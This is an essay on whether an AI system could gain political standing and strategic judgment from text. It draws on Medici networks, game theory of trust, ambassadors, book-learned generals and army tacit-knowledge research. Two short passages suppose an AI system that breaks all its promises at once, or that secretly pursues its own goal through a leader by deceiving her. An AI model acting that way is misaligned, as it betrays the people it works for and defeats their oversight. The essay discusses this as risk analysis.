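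Network analysts measure this as betweenness, roughly how often the shortest route between two other people runs through a given person. The textbook chapter *Betweenness Centrality* adds that the Medici had interests on both sides of the quarrel between old and new families, so when the fiscal troubles of the 1420s set those families against each other, only Cosimo could deal with most of them. Requests had to come to him, and he typically ended a meeting by saying little more than that he would look into it.

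Padgett and Ansell do not think Cosimo de' Medici planned his party. In their account, it formed around him, and he suddenly saw what it could do only during a war with Milan. He therefore held his position before he understood it. More than five centuries later, Padgett and Ansell came to understand much of it from tax registers, letters and other records, without holding any such position themselves.

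The membership figures do not support the view, held by almost all contemporaries, that the conflict was between old patricians and rising new men, with the Medici as the new men's champions. On this point, the records were a better guide than living in Florence. However, Kent's sample leans towards families active in the factions, so it gives less information about the families that stayed out.

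### When a promise is worth believing

Much of a politician's standing is trust. Game theorists study trust with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the leader and a member trade support every month, and each can keep the bargain or break it. The four possible payoffs are:

- *T*, the temptation, for breaking the bargain while the other keeps it
- *R*, the reward, for each when both keep it
- *P*, the punishment, for each when both break it
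- *S*, the sucker's payoff, for keeping it while the other breaks it

The payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, and in this example *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. In a single month, each side does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does.

If they expect to deal again, the future matters too. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to next month compared with this one. The weight is lower if the player is impatient or thinks the dealings may end. Suppose also that each player keeps the bargain until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again. Keeping it forever is worth

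*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

Breaking it now brings *T* once and *P* in every later month, which is worth

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good if *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *δ* = 0.6, keeping the bargain is worth 7.5 and breaking it 6.5. At *δ* = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7.

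Suppose the member would give next month a weight of 0.9 if he were sure the leader would keep her post until then, but he thinks she has only an even chance of doing so. If her successor will not take over the bargain, his *δ* is 0.45 and he does better by breaking it, even though her honesty and his knowledge of her have not changed. This is one reason why leaders whom everyone expects to fall have trouble getting others to keep their promises.

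A high enough *δ* makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to break the bargain every month, each does best by breaking it too, however much they care about the future. To cooperate, both must expect to deal with each other again and expect the other to keep the bargain. Reading changes only the reader's expectations. A system that had read every letter a member wrote might predict him very well, but the member would still not know what to expect from the system. He could find out only by dealing with it or by hearing from people who had.

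The second route, in which members compare notes, is how what Neustadt called professional reputation spreads. Suppose ten members will all abandon the leader for good if she cheats any one of them. Cheating just one is then worthwhile only if her *δ* is below 1/11, about 0.09. But since she would lose all ten anyway, she could cheat them all at once, which raises the threshold back to 0.5. Reputation therefore does much more to prevent an isolated broken promise than a general betrayal. This matters for AI risk because a system that has kept many small promises might still break all its promises at once.

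Real promises are also vaguer than moves in a game. In a blog post, the sociologist Kieran Healy recalls Eric Leifer's description of game theory as the analysis of "games that do not have to be played" (Healy 2003, *Robust Action*). Healy argues that ambiguity is vital when people are scheming against each other and nobody knows how things will turn out. According to a contemporary, Cosimo de' Medici's replies were often short and could be taken two ways. The threat of retaliation works only if people can tell that someone has broken a promise, which must have been difficult with him.

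### Meeting in person

If trust depends on expectations, meeting someone could help by showing what they intend, or just by starting the two people's dealings with each other. In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), the political scientist Marcus Holmes drew on neuroscience to argue that people in the same room can pick up each other's intentions in ways that letters do not allow. His cases include Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev.

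Such impressions can be wrong. After first meeting Hitler, in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man he could rely on to keep his word. Laboratory evidence also suggests that people overrate their ability to judge sincerity. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) pooled judgments from more than 24,000 people, who told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of them were judging strangers, though, whereas the leader who thought a promise came too fast had probably known the member for years.

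### Career diplomats and the president's friends

The United States allows an unusual comparison between acquaintance and standing, because about two-thirds of its ambassadors have traditionally come from the career Foreign Service and presidents pick the rest from outside it. *The Donor-To-Ambassador Pipeline* (Wieand and Marsco, 2023), a report for a group that campaigns against the practice, gives figures from the law professor Ryan Scoville's study of 1,900 nominees since Reagan. Before their nomination, 82% of career nominees had lived or worked in the region where they would serve, compared with 15% of political nominees. All the career nominees had worked on foreign policy for the federal government, but 48% of the political nominees had.

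Many political appointees are relative amateurs in diplomacy but are close to the president. Goldfien (2024), in *Just Patronage?*, argues that this closeness has diplomatic value because a foreign government needs to know whether an ambassador can deliver what he agrees to. It may find an amateur who is close to the president more believable than an expert who is not. Goldfien predicted that presidents would often give up expertise to send such people on important assignments, even after accounting for patronage, and he reports support for this in appointments from Reagan to Trump. This is evidence about whom presidents choose, and it does not directly show that foreign governments believe those people more.

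Studies disagree about how well political appointees perform as ambassadors. Haglund (2014), in *Priorities, Personal Characteristics, and Performance*, compared them with career officials. A study based on State Department inspection reports found that political ambassadors "perform worse generally than career diplomats", including on the quality of embassy reporting (quoted by the political scientist Paul MacDonald in an article for the website Good Authority). Lewis (2024) reviews similar results for the rest of the federal government. Programmes run by political appointees tend to get lower management scores than comparable programmes run by career officials, and the gap is largest when the appointees come from the president's campaign.

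Inspection reports are a doubtful measure of influence abroad, because inspectors look closely at how an ambassador runs the embassy. The State Department's inspector general reviewed 52 such reports from 2017 to 2020 and found leadership deficiencies at 17 missions, but 43 of the 52 ambassadors were carrying out their instructions on representing the country, which included reporting and building contacts. MacDonald suggests that career diplomats might earn better marks simply because they know the department's culture.

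MacDonald (2021) studied a different outcome, whether the host countries of 2,730 American ambassadors between 1946 and 2014 got into military crises with the United States. Political appointees tend to go to rich, quiet democracies, so a simple comparison would make them look better than they are. He therefore matched countries with a similar estimated chance of a crisis. Countries with political appointees still had fewer crises.

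Among political appointees, ambassadors with a personal connection to the president saw fewer crises than relative outsiders. MacDonald suggests that they could convey the president's wishes more credibly. Those who had worked in politics or the military also did better than those from business or law. These results fit the idea that standing and general skill can make up for not knowing the country well. But matching removes only the differences that a researcher has measured, and a president may send his friends to places where he already expects to get on well with the government. Avoiding war is also a very crude measure of an ambassador's performance.

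*Bringing Home The Bacon*, a study of 164 ambassadors from 2002 to 2020, found that when a former governor or legislator became ambassador, exports from their home state to the host country rose by ten percentage points on average compared with other states. The study attributes this to the politicians' knowledge and incentives. Their old contacts at home could also explain the rise, and the comparison cannot easily separate the two explanations.

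An ambassador can do little with the title alone, as a case in Iceland shows. Wieand and Marsco describe Jeffrey Ross Gunter, a dermatologist and Republican donor whom President Trump sent there as ambassador, although he had no foreign policy experience and had never visited the country. He had seven deputies in fourteen months, then left to work from California. The State Department's European bureau was told to bypass him and deal directly with the Icelandic foreign ministry.

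Researchers will soon have many more political appointees to study. The administration nominated 64 political appointees and six career officers as ambassadors in 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association.

### What an AI system could obtain

A system could get to know particular people quite easily if somebody gave it the right documents. The leader's whips keep notes, and her office has years of letters and messages. Secrecy keeps these out of the public record, but she has good reason to share them with a system that works for her. It could learn that a certain member wants to be asked in person, and perhaps that he tends to break promises he makes quickly. Such documents have limits, though. One of Cosimo's opponents complained in a letter that even Cosimo's intimates and servants could hardly understand him, and people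 leave things out of messages they expect others to read.

To build standing, a system needs a history of dealings that other people know about. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, but developers can give it a memory, which could hold a fuller record of promises than any whip keeps. The member must still expect to deal with the same system next month, and the system must have something he wants. If the developer replaces the model or clears its memory, his *δ* falls, just as it did when he thought the leader might lose office. He might not mind the change if the leader or the developer promised to honour the system's agreements.

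People may also treat a partner differently because it is a machine. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more with a learning program than with human partners when they thought the program was human, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenters told them it was a machine.

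Fabian Dvorak and colleagues reported a related result for a language model in *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025), an online experiment with 3,552 people. Participants became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or the model. In both experiments, strangers played for small sums, so the results are weak evidence of what people would expect from a system that had kept its promises for a year. Whether the other side believes a model is also a separate question from how well the model negotiates.

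A system could also work through people who already have standing. Cosimo often acted through a deputy, and an ambassador is a deputy too. The hiring that *AI is not normal technology* suggested might not be necessary. If the leader comes to rely on the system's advice, it can suggest what she says to the member, who then hears it from someone he has trusted for years. The system needs standing only with the leader.

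Under this arrangement, the member trusts the leader rather than the system, so the system loses the benefit of that trust if she stops listening to it or leaves office. The system also relies on her to report how the call went. If the system secretly pursues a different goal from hers, it has to deceive the person best placed to notice. A hired agent raises the same problem that Goldfien describes for ambassadors, since the other side will ask whether he can deliver what he promises. If he hides whom he works for, he risks his own reputation and will probably charge for that risk.

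A system can't acquire some kinds of standing, however much it remembers. Florentine families secured alliances by marrying their children to each other, and men put up bonds for exiled friends at some risk to their own money and reputations. A system can't marry into a family, take a seat in parliament or go to prison for breaking its word. If someone insists on that kind of guarantee, the system would have to find a person willing to give it.

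## The record of strategists who learned from books

Reading cannot give a strategist standing, but it might still teach judgment and timing. People have used examples to argue about this since antiquity, and their favorite examples are strategists who learned from books and failed.

### Marius, Lucullus and Polybius

In 107 BC Gaius Marius became consul, the first in his family, and took over the war against Jugurtha, king of Numidia. In *The War with Jugurtha*, Sallust gives him a speech about the nobles who resented this. Marius says he knows men who began reading Roman history and Greek military treatises only after winning the consulship, and that such commanders often have to find someone else to command them. He says he learned in the field what they learned from books, and asks the crowd whether words or deeds are worth more.

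Sallust wrote this more than sixty years later, and ancient historians usually composed the speeches in their works. A note in J. S. Watson's edition of Sallust's *Bellum Iugurthinum* mentions one editor's theory that the speech is really mocking the general Lucullus. Another editor objects that Lucullus was far too young for Marius to have meant him, but allows that Sallust might have.

Lucullus is the best example of a strategist who learned from books. In the translation of Cicero that EpicureanFriends publishes as *Academic Questions*, he leaves Rome to fight King Mithridates "entirely ignorant of military affairs" and arrives in Asia "a perfect general", having spent the journey questioning experts and reading about great achievements. Cicero also credits him with an almost divine memory for facts.

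The story that Lucullus learned to be a general on a voyage is probably untrue, because Plutarch's *Life of Lucullus* describes his military experience before it. He had shown courage as a young man in Rome's war against its Italian allies, and the general Sulla then used him for business of the highest importance. One winter he set out with six small ships, through seas the enemy controlled, to collect a fleet. Plutarch also says he defeated some of Mithridates's ships off Lectum. When Mytilene revolted, he won a battle there and besieged the city. He then sailed away in broad daylight, came back secretly, and ambushed the defenders as they ran out to plunder his camp.

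Cicero was introducing Lucullus as a speaker in a philosophical dialogue, and a general who had learned by study suited that role. In the same passage, Cicero says that precepts can never teach what experience does. He presents Lucullus as a genius who did not need the experience, so the story, even if true, would not show that an ordinary reader could learn generalship the same way.

Lucullus's later trouble was political. After years of victories in the East, his soldiers stopped following him, and Plutarch says only news of a defeat elsewhere shamed them into marching. A subordinate then lost over 7,000 men, and Lucullus had to hide him from the furious troops. Rome soon gave command of the war to Pompey. Lucullus had held the command for about seven years by then, so practice had not corrected this weakness either.

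The Greek historian Polybius, a former cavalry commander, seems at first to agree with Marius. In book 12 of his *Histories* he attacks Timaeus, a rival who had spent nearly fifty years in Athens among documents. He compares historians like Timaeus to doctors who learned medicine from theory and speak well but cannot help a patient, and to pilots who steer by a book. He also mocks the historian Ephorus, who described sea battles well but whose account of the land battle at Mantinea proves wrong when a reader checks the movements against the terrain.

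Polybius objects to writers who have never seen war or politics. He thinks their books are useless to readers, and he explains how to write better ones. A historian, he says, should give the situation, people's motives, what they actually said, and why it worked or failed, so that readers can apply the lesson to similar circumstances. In the extracts in Parallel Narratives' *Polybius*, he adds that only history can give a statesman precedents for finding allies or getting others to cooperate. Living people disguise their purposes to suit the moment, he says, whereas events have already tested the purposes of the dead. Elsewhere he lists three ways to learn generalship: reading history, taking instruction from experienced men, and practice. He complains that the generals of his own league had neglected all three. So Polybius thought that text could convey a good deal of the skill if the right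 person had written it.

### Five failures

The Chinese idiom for armchair strategy, "talking about war on paper", refers to Zhao Kuo, who lost the army of the state of Zhao at Changping in 260 BC. The story comes from Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, written about a century and a half later. Zhao Kuo had studied military books since boyhood and could out-argue his father, a successful general. In a popular retelling, 5000yan's *Glue the Peg, Play the Zither*, a minister tells the king that appointing him on his reputation would be like gluing down a zither's tuning pegs, so that the player could no longer retune it. The king still replaced the cautious Lian Po with Zhao Kuo. Zhao Kuo attacked, the army of the state of Qin surrounded him, and an arrow killed him as he tried to break out. 5000yan's *Fighting Wars on Paper* repeats the traditional claim that the victors buried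 400,000 men alive, a number that many historians doubt.

Zhao Kuo's mother also begged the king not to send him, but she did not mention books. In Chinese Text Project's *Mother of Zhao General Kuo*, she says that his father personally served food to dozens of people, had hundreds of friends, and gave the king's gifts to his officers, whereas her son took the gifts home and looked for land to buy. She adds that when he received his officers, none of them dared to look up at him. If she was right, he lacked political skill, but nothing suggests that his reading was the cause.

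Zhao Kuo also lacked information that no book could have given him. Polybius says that nothing matters more to a general than knowing his opponent's character (Parallel Narratives, *Polybius Describes How to Assess the Characteristics of Good Leaders*). Qin knew enough about Zhao Kuo to spread a rumour that he was the only general it feared, which helped get him appointed. It then secretly gave command to Bai Qi, its most formidable general. Lian Po, who was experienced, had already lost several engagements at Changping, so an experienced general might have lost the battle too.

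Sima Qian may also have shaped the story. The Japanese scholar Sugiyama argues that the chapter uses its generals to show a side of human character, with Zhao Kuo as a foil for the others. In *History and Lore*, Amelia Ying Qin finds fabricated passages in Sima Qian's chapter on the ruling house of Zhao. Her finding is a reason for some caution about the tidy moral of Zhao Kuo's story, though it doesn't show that Sima Qian invented his bookishness.

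Plato went to Syracuse in about 367 BC to help educate its young tyrant, Dionysius II. The main source is the *Seventh Letter*, which scholars are not sure Plato wrote. It says he went partly because he would have been ashamed to be a man of mere words. Within about four months, Dionysius had banished Dion, the courtier who had arranged the visit. Plato returned in 361 and needed help from a friendly statesman in Tarentum to get away. He never governed in Syracuse, so the episode tests whether a philosopher can reform a tyrant, which would be hard for any adviser. Dion had studied with Plato but also had years of experience at court and on embassies. He seized the city in 357, and conspirators murdered him three years later.

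Machiavelli persuaded Florence to raise a militia, partly because he admired the citizen armies of ancient Rome. In August 1512 a Spanish army broke into the nearby town of Prato, and the militiamen defending it fled. The sack of Prato brought down the republic, and Machiavelli lost his job. By then he had been an official for fourteen years, and the same militia had helped to starve Pisa into surrender in 1509. The militiamen at Prato were part-time soldiers facing veterans, and part-time soldiers raised by practical men have often fled in the same situation.

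Matteo Bandello, a writer of tales, describes how the soldier Giovanni de' Medici invited Machiavelli to draw up 3,000 infantry outside Milan in 1526, in a formation from his *Art of War*. Machiavelli kept them in the sun for more than two hours without managing it. Giovanni then did it in moments with the help of his drummers. Bandello claimed to have been there, but he published the story in 1554, in the dedication to one of his tales, where a joke about a theorist made a good opening. If it happened, Machiavelli lacked the skill of moving a crowd with voices and drums. Books convey such tacit knowledge badly, but a strategist can delegate this task to a sergeant.

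Henry Halleck, a Union general in the American Civil War, wrote a textbook on the art of war and was nicknamed "Old Brains". In the spring of 1862 he led more than 100,000 men towards Corinth, Mississippi. They took about a month to cover some twenty miles, digging trenches as they went, and the Confederates escaped. People usually compare him with Ulysses Grant, who admitted in his memoirs that he had not opened a book of tactics between leaving West Point, the American military academy, and taking over his first regiment in 1861. Grant then read the first lesson of one and improvised the rest.

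Halleck and Grant were both West Point graduates, however, so they do not offer a comparison between a general with book learning and one without it. Grant had also seen much more fighting, in the war with Mexico. Lincoln's explanation, according to his secretary John Hay, was that Halleck lost his nerve after a defeat in 1862 and was afterwards little more than "a first-rate clerk". Lincoln seems to describe a lack of what Clausewitz called resolution.

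Michael Ignatieff is the best modern case, because he described his own failure in *Fire and Ashes* (2013). He was a Harvard professor and Isaiah Berlin's biographer, so he presumably knew Berlin's views on political judgment as well as anyone. He returned to Canada in 2005 to enter politics. In the 2011 election, the Liberal Party fell from 77 seats to 34 under his leadership, and he lost his own seat.

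Ignatieff emphasizes what he calls standing, a politician's right to a hearing. Conservative advertisements said that he was "just visiting", and he believes voters who accepted this stopped listening to him. As a defeated politician, he may prefer this explanation because it is less damaging to him than others. But if he is right, much of what he lacked was standing rather than knowledge. He also made at least one clear mistake of timing. In September 2009 he announced that he would try to bring down the government, although the public did not want another election, and his party's support fell.

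### The practice behind the successes

Vo Nguyen Giap, who had taught history in Hanoi and had no formal military training, commanded the army that defeated France at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He knew Napoleon's campaigns well, and he reportedly told a French general that T. E. Lawrence's *Seven Pillars of Wisdom* was his fighting gospel.

Giap also had almost ten years of practice before Dien Bien Phu. In December 1944 he led 34 people against two small outposts. By 1950 he was taking French positions along the Chinese border, with Chinese help. In January 1951 he sent massed infantry across open ground at Vinh Yen, where French artillery and napalm destroyed the attack. He lost twice more that year. At Dien Bien Phu he called off an assault planned for January 1954 and had his guns dragged back. He attacked in March, when he was better prepared, and later called the postponement the hardest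 decision of his career. He had already made the mistake of attacking too soon, though perhaps he could have learned the danger from his books.

Lenin, another leader whom Berlin discussed, wrote much of his work in libraries and studied Clausewitz closely during the First World War. His reading did not enable him to predict when a revolution would come. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see its decisive battles, and the tsar abdicated less than two months later. In October he judged the moment well, insisting on an immediate seizure of power while two of his closest colleagues objected. By then he was following events in Russia week by week and had spent more than twenty years founding newspapers, splitting committees and outlasting rivals. In 1920, with still more experience, he sent the Red Army towards Warsaw expecting Polish workers to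 welcome it, but they did not.

Winfield Scott was a Virginia lawyer who joined the American army without any military schooling. In 1814 he drilled a brigade at Buffalo from a French manual, for many hours a day over roughly three months, and in July it stood up to British regulars at Chippawa. Scott had a book, like Machiavelli in Bandello's story, but he had also fought in two campaigns, and he drilled his men for months rather than an afternoon.

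### Why failures are not a rate

The important number is how often book-learned people succeed when they try, and none of these lists gives it. Famous failures are a bad guide to it, partly because theorists seldom get command, which leaves few attempts to count. A scholar's defeat also makes a better story than a veteran's. And when a veteran fails, people blame his character, his luck or his enemy, but hardly ever his reliance on experience.

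Canada's Liberals are an example of the last of these. They won 172 seats in 2000, then fell to 135 in 2004 and 103 in 2006 under Paul Martin, who had been finance minister for nearly nine years. They fell again, to 77, under Stéphane Dion, a former professor who had also been a minister for most of the previous decade. Ignatieff's loss was the largest, but the party had already lost more than half its seats under two much more experienced leaders, and nobody cites Martin's losses as proof that long service makes politicians worse.

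A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 practised people and 100 book-learned people each make one attempt at high command, and 30% of each group succeed. That leaves 700 failures by practised people and 70 by book-learned people. Suppose also that only 2% of the practised group's failures become famous, because such failures are ordinary, while 40% of the book-learned group's do, because they make a good lesson. The book-learned group would then account for 28 of the 42 famous failures, or two-thirds, although it made about 9% of the attempts and succeeded at the same rate as the practised group.

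The next table keeps everything about the practised people the same and changes only how good the book-learned people are.

| Book-learned success rate (invented) | Their failures | Famous ones | Share of all famous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 36 | 72% |
| 30% | 70 | 28 | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 59% |

Under these assumptions, a count of famous failures would look almost the same whether people who learned from books were a third as successful as practised people or clearly more successful than them.

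The successes are subject to selection bias too. Giap and Lenin are famous because they won, but many well-read revolutionaries went to prison or never gained power. Book-learned people who get command may also be unusually able or well supported. If so, even a success rate equal to that of commanders who learned from experience would overstate the value of reading.

Strategists who did not read are also hard to find. Grant spent four years at a military academy, and Clausewitz, who wanted commanders to study, served in his first campaign at twelve. Most historical comparisons are between people who both read and fought, but in different proportions.

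### Trained and untrained generals

The American Civil War seems to offer better evidence than anecdotes. Both sides gave high rank to West Point graduates and to "political generals", chosen for their influence with a party, a state or an immigrant community. Some of the political generals did badly. Nathaniel Banks, a former Speaker of the House, lost to Stonewall Jackson in the Shenandoah Valley in 1862 and led a failed expedition up the Red River in 1864.

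Counting victories is a poor way to judge West Point graduates' skill, though. By a widely repeated tally, they commanded both armies in 55 of the war's 60 largest battles and one army in the other five. They therefore suffered nearly all the large defeats as well as winning nearly all the large victories. They faced non-graduates in only five of these battles, far too few to estimate whether they performed better.

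Smaller battles add cases, but they are hard to interpret. At New Market in May 1864, the Union political general Franz Sigel, a graduate of a German military academy, lost to the Confederate general John Breckinridge, a lawyer and former vice president. By then, Breckinridge had been fighting for more than two years.

Commands were not assigned at random either. John Logan, a congressman from Illinois, took over the Army of the Tennessee in the middle of the battle of Atlanta, after the Confederates killed its commander, and repelled the attack. William Sherman then gave the army to a West Point graduate, partly because he thought men like Logan cared more about their political careers than soldiering. Untrained generals who did well could therefore be passed over for the commands on which historians would later judge them.

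In *The War within the Union High Command* (2003), the historian Thomas Goss also objects that battles alone are the wrong measure of political generals, because Lincoln appointed them largely to hold together support for the war. By that standard, a general who brought in thousands of recruits and lost a skirmish may have been a good appointment. If Goss is right, the comparison also mixes political skill with strategic skill, and each group may have been better at one of them.

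Even a clear result in favour of West Point would not settle whether books can teach strategy, because its graduates had both read more about war than the political generals and had more practice. The academy taught mostly mathematics and engineering, with a little military theory, and most graduates then served in the army. Comparing graduates who had stayed in the army with those who had left years before 1861 would be more informative, since their schooling was the same. Grant and Sherman, the Union's two most successful commanders, had left, as had Halleck and George McClellan, two of its most criticised.

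### What carries over to a model

Cicero described Lucullus as a general who had read many histories and had a superb memory. A language model has processed far more history than Lucullus or any other general could have read, and Polybius gives a reason to think this breadth matters. He wrote that readers of separate histories of Sicily and Spain cannot see how Rome came to rule the known world, because the connections between the wars are visible only when the histories are read together. A model might find such connections across thousands of wars and governments.

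Reading widely also helps with unreliable stories. A reader who has only Cicero will conclude that a clever man can become a general on a sea voyage, but one who also has Plutarch can correct this. But a model that learns from what people chose to write down also learns the bias in their choices. If scholars' defeats become famous twenty times as often as veterans' defeats, as in the invented example, adding more of the same stories will not reveal how often each group is actually defeated. The model would need records of ordinary attempts, or some understanding of why people tell these stories.

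Practice does not carry over in the same way, and there is no historical example of someone who read about strategy but had no practice at all. Zhao Kuo grew up in a general's household, and Ignatieff had dealt with colleagues, editors and rivals for decades before he dealt with voters. A model trained only on text would have less practice than either of them, so neither Giap's success nor Zhao Kuo's defeat shows whether it could command an army.

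Giap may have learned from his defeat at Vinh Yen that massed infantry cannot cross open ground under artillery and napalm, which anyone can learn from an account of the battle. He may also have learned which of his officers would tell him the truth when an attack was failing. Readers could learn that only if he or somebody close to him had written it down.

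## Whether experience measurably improves leaders and their judgment

Giap, Grant and Lenin all read as well as practised, so their careers cannot show how much they learned from practice. If practice teaches judgment, people with more practice should do better on average than people with less. Researchers have looked for that difference among army officers, presidents and political forecasters, and mostly found it small or absent.

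### A test for army officers

In the 1990s a team from Yale, West Point and the US Army's research institute tried to find out what successful officers had learned on the job that the Army had not taught them. Interviewers asked 81 officers to describe an experience that had taught them something about leadership. A panel of military experts kept the lessons that came from the officers' own experience, guided action and had little support in official training.

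*Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders* (Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues, 1999) reports that interviews with officers produced 174 lessons, which the team rewrote as if-then rules. Under one rule, an officer whose boss says something wrong in public and doesn't ask for comments should address the disputed point and say nothing about anyone's character or motives, to spare the boss embarrassment. The officers could state these lessons when interviewers asked, so the project captured tacit knowledge that people had not yet put into words, and probably missed knowledge that they couldn't put into words.

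The team then asked other officers to rate the lessons and looked for those that best separated experienced officers from novices. It turned some of these into written scenarios, each with 5 to 15 possible responses. In one, a company commander has a superior who takes out his anger on whoever brings bad news. The responses include bringing a solution along with every problem, asking the sergeant major to talk to him, and telling him as little as possible. The officer taking the test rates each response from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good).

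Psychologists call this format a situational judgment test, and they score it by comparing the answers with those of experts. The Army's experts were officers who had come through highly competitive selection for schools or commands. For each response, let *x* be the officer's rating, *m* the experts' average rating and *s* the standard deviation of the experts' ratings. The officer's score is

(1/*σ*) × the sum of (*x* − *m*)²/*s* over all responses,

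where *σ* measures how widely the officer spreads his own ratings. If the experts average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, an officer who answers 5 adds 9 to the sum. If the experts disagree more and their standard deviation is 2, the same answer adds only 4.5. Dividing by *σ* keeps officers who use the whole scale from looking less expert than cautious ones. A low score means that the officer agrees with the experts, which the researchers treat as having more tacit knowledge.

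Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, gave the test to 562 officers from 44 battalions at six posts: 368 platoon leaders, 163 company commanders and 31 battalion commanders. Each level had its own version of the test. The officers also took a test of verbal ability and a tacit-knowledge test for business managers. They then rated the leadership of others in their battalion on a seven-point scale, overall and separately for handling people and handling tasks.

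The correlations below are between test scores and those ratings. The published figures are negative because low scores mean more tacit knowledge. The signs are reversed here, so a positive number means that officers who agreed more with the experts tended to get better ratings.

| Officers | Rated by superiors | Rated by peers | Rated by subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leaders | .14 overall, .20 people, .14 tasks | Nothing significant (.03 to .08) | Not collected |
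| Company commanders | Nothing significant for the whole test | .19 overall, .20 tasks | Nothing significant for the whole test |
| Battalion commanders | .42 overall only | Not collected | Nothing significant |

The correlation of .42 comes from only 24 commanders, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .02 to .70.

For company commanders, Hedlund and colleagues found two clusters of questions that predicted ratings better than the whole test did. Questions about dealing with the boss correlated .17 with superiors' overall ratings, and questions about motivating subordinates correlated .15 with subordinates' ratings on tasks. The pattern is plausible, but it needs checking in a new sample because the researchers found the clusters by analysing the same officers' answers.

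### What a correlation of .20 means

With a correlation of .20, and the usual assumption that both measures follow a bell curve, the platoon leader with more tacit knowledge in a random pair will have the better rating for handling people about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An officer one standard deviation closer to the experts can expect a rating about a quarter of a point higher on the seven-point scale. Differences in tacit knowledge account for 4% of the variation in ratings.

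The true relationship may be stronger, because both measures are noisy. The platoon leaders' test had a reliability of .69, where 1 means no random error, and each rating from a superior was usually one person's opinion. If those ratings had a reliability of .5, which is only an assumption, the correlation without noise would be .20/√(.69 × .5), or about .34. The guess would then be right about 61% of the time.

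The choice of experts may bias the result in the other direction, because the experts had reached their positions partly through high ratings from their own superiors. An officer who answers as they do may therefore hold opinions that superiors like, and Hedlund and colleagues say that the link with superiors' ratings is unsurprising for this reason. Peers did not rate platoon leaders with more tacit knowledge any higher, and on some individual questions, officers who agreed with the experts got worse ratings. The test may partly measure skill at satisfying a boss, which is a political skill and useful for someone seeking power, but isn't the same as leading soldiers well.

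### Months in the job

The researchers expected officers to acquire this knowledge through experience. But time in the current job did not correlate significantly with test scores at any of the three levels, and among platoon leaders the correlation was .02. Time in the job also did not predict anyone's ratings of the officers.

Hedlund and colleagues explain that what people learn from experience matters, not how much of it they have. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any result. If longer-serving officers had scored higher, the researchers could have taken that as a sign that people learn from experience.

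A better reason for caution is that officers at the same level differed so little in experience. Platoon leaders had been in the job for about seven months on average, with a standard deviation of about six. The study mostly compared lieutenants a few months into a first command with lieutenants a year into one, so it provides very little evidence about what twenty years would teach them.

Comparisons over longer periods give mixed results, according to a review by Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*. In some studies, salespeople and managers with more years of experience scored higher. In two others, one of civilian managers and one of military leaders, people who had spent longer in a job or organisation scored lower. Higher rank was more consistently associated with higher scores, and the review suggests that rank may be a better measure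 of experience because people who learn quickly also move on quickly.

The results for rank could have two explanations. Colonels may know more than lieutenants because their extra years taught them, or because the Army promotes the lieutenants who already learn fast. Psotka, Legree and Gray (2007), in *Collaboration and Self Assessment*, note that a later way of scoring the Army test separated senior from junior officers effectively, but both explanations predict that result. Researchers would have to test the same officers repeatedly over their careers to distinguish between the two explanations.

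The 2002 review also describes an experiment in which some participants received prompts to help them learn. Those who improved the most on a tacit-knowledge test had received prompts that helped them either pick out the relevant information in a situation or combine it using rules of thumb. The review also suggests that people could learn from written scenarios based on successful leaders' experiences. So the researchers who did most to measure tacit knowledge believed that text could pass some of it on.

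### Whether the test measures intelligence

Robert Sternberg, the Yale psychologist behind this research, and his colleagues claimed much more in *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life* (2000). They said that practical intelligence is distinct from general intelligence, which seems to contribute to performance on nearly all mental tests, and that practical intelligence predicts success at least as well.

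In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, Gottfredson (2003) replied that the book's two main theoretical propositions are plausible only if one ignores considerable evidence against them. She argued that its six main empirical claims rest on selective reporting. She also objected that a few small studies in five occupations, whatever they found, could not displace general intelligence, which a century of research supports.

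Michael McDaniel and Deborah Whetzel argued in *Situational Judgment Test Research* (2005) that tacit-knowledge tests are ordinary situational judgment tests, which employers had been using for decades. Earlier research had estimated that such tests correlate .46 with general intelligence, after correction for measurement error. McDaniel and Whetzel held that the tests measure several things, including intelligence and personality, and give no evidence of a separate practical ability.

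That estimate may be somewhat high for the Army test. A larger review by McDaniel and others in 2007 put the correlation at about .35 for tests that ask how good each response is, as the Army's does, and about .19 for tests that ask people what they would do. In the Army study, tacit knowledge correlated .18 with the analogies part of the verbal test among platoon leaders and .25 among company commanders. These figures are probably too low, because the Army had selected its officers partly on education, and correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is fairly able.

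Sternberg replied to Gottfredson in the same issue, arguing that she had criticised one part of a larger research programme. He described his broader theory, in which intelligence has analytical, creative and practical sides, and listed evidence for it from several kinds of study. Gottfredson then answered him. Evidence for the broader theory doesn't show what the Army test measures, so the Army's own results matter more here.

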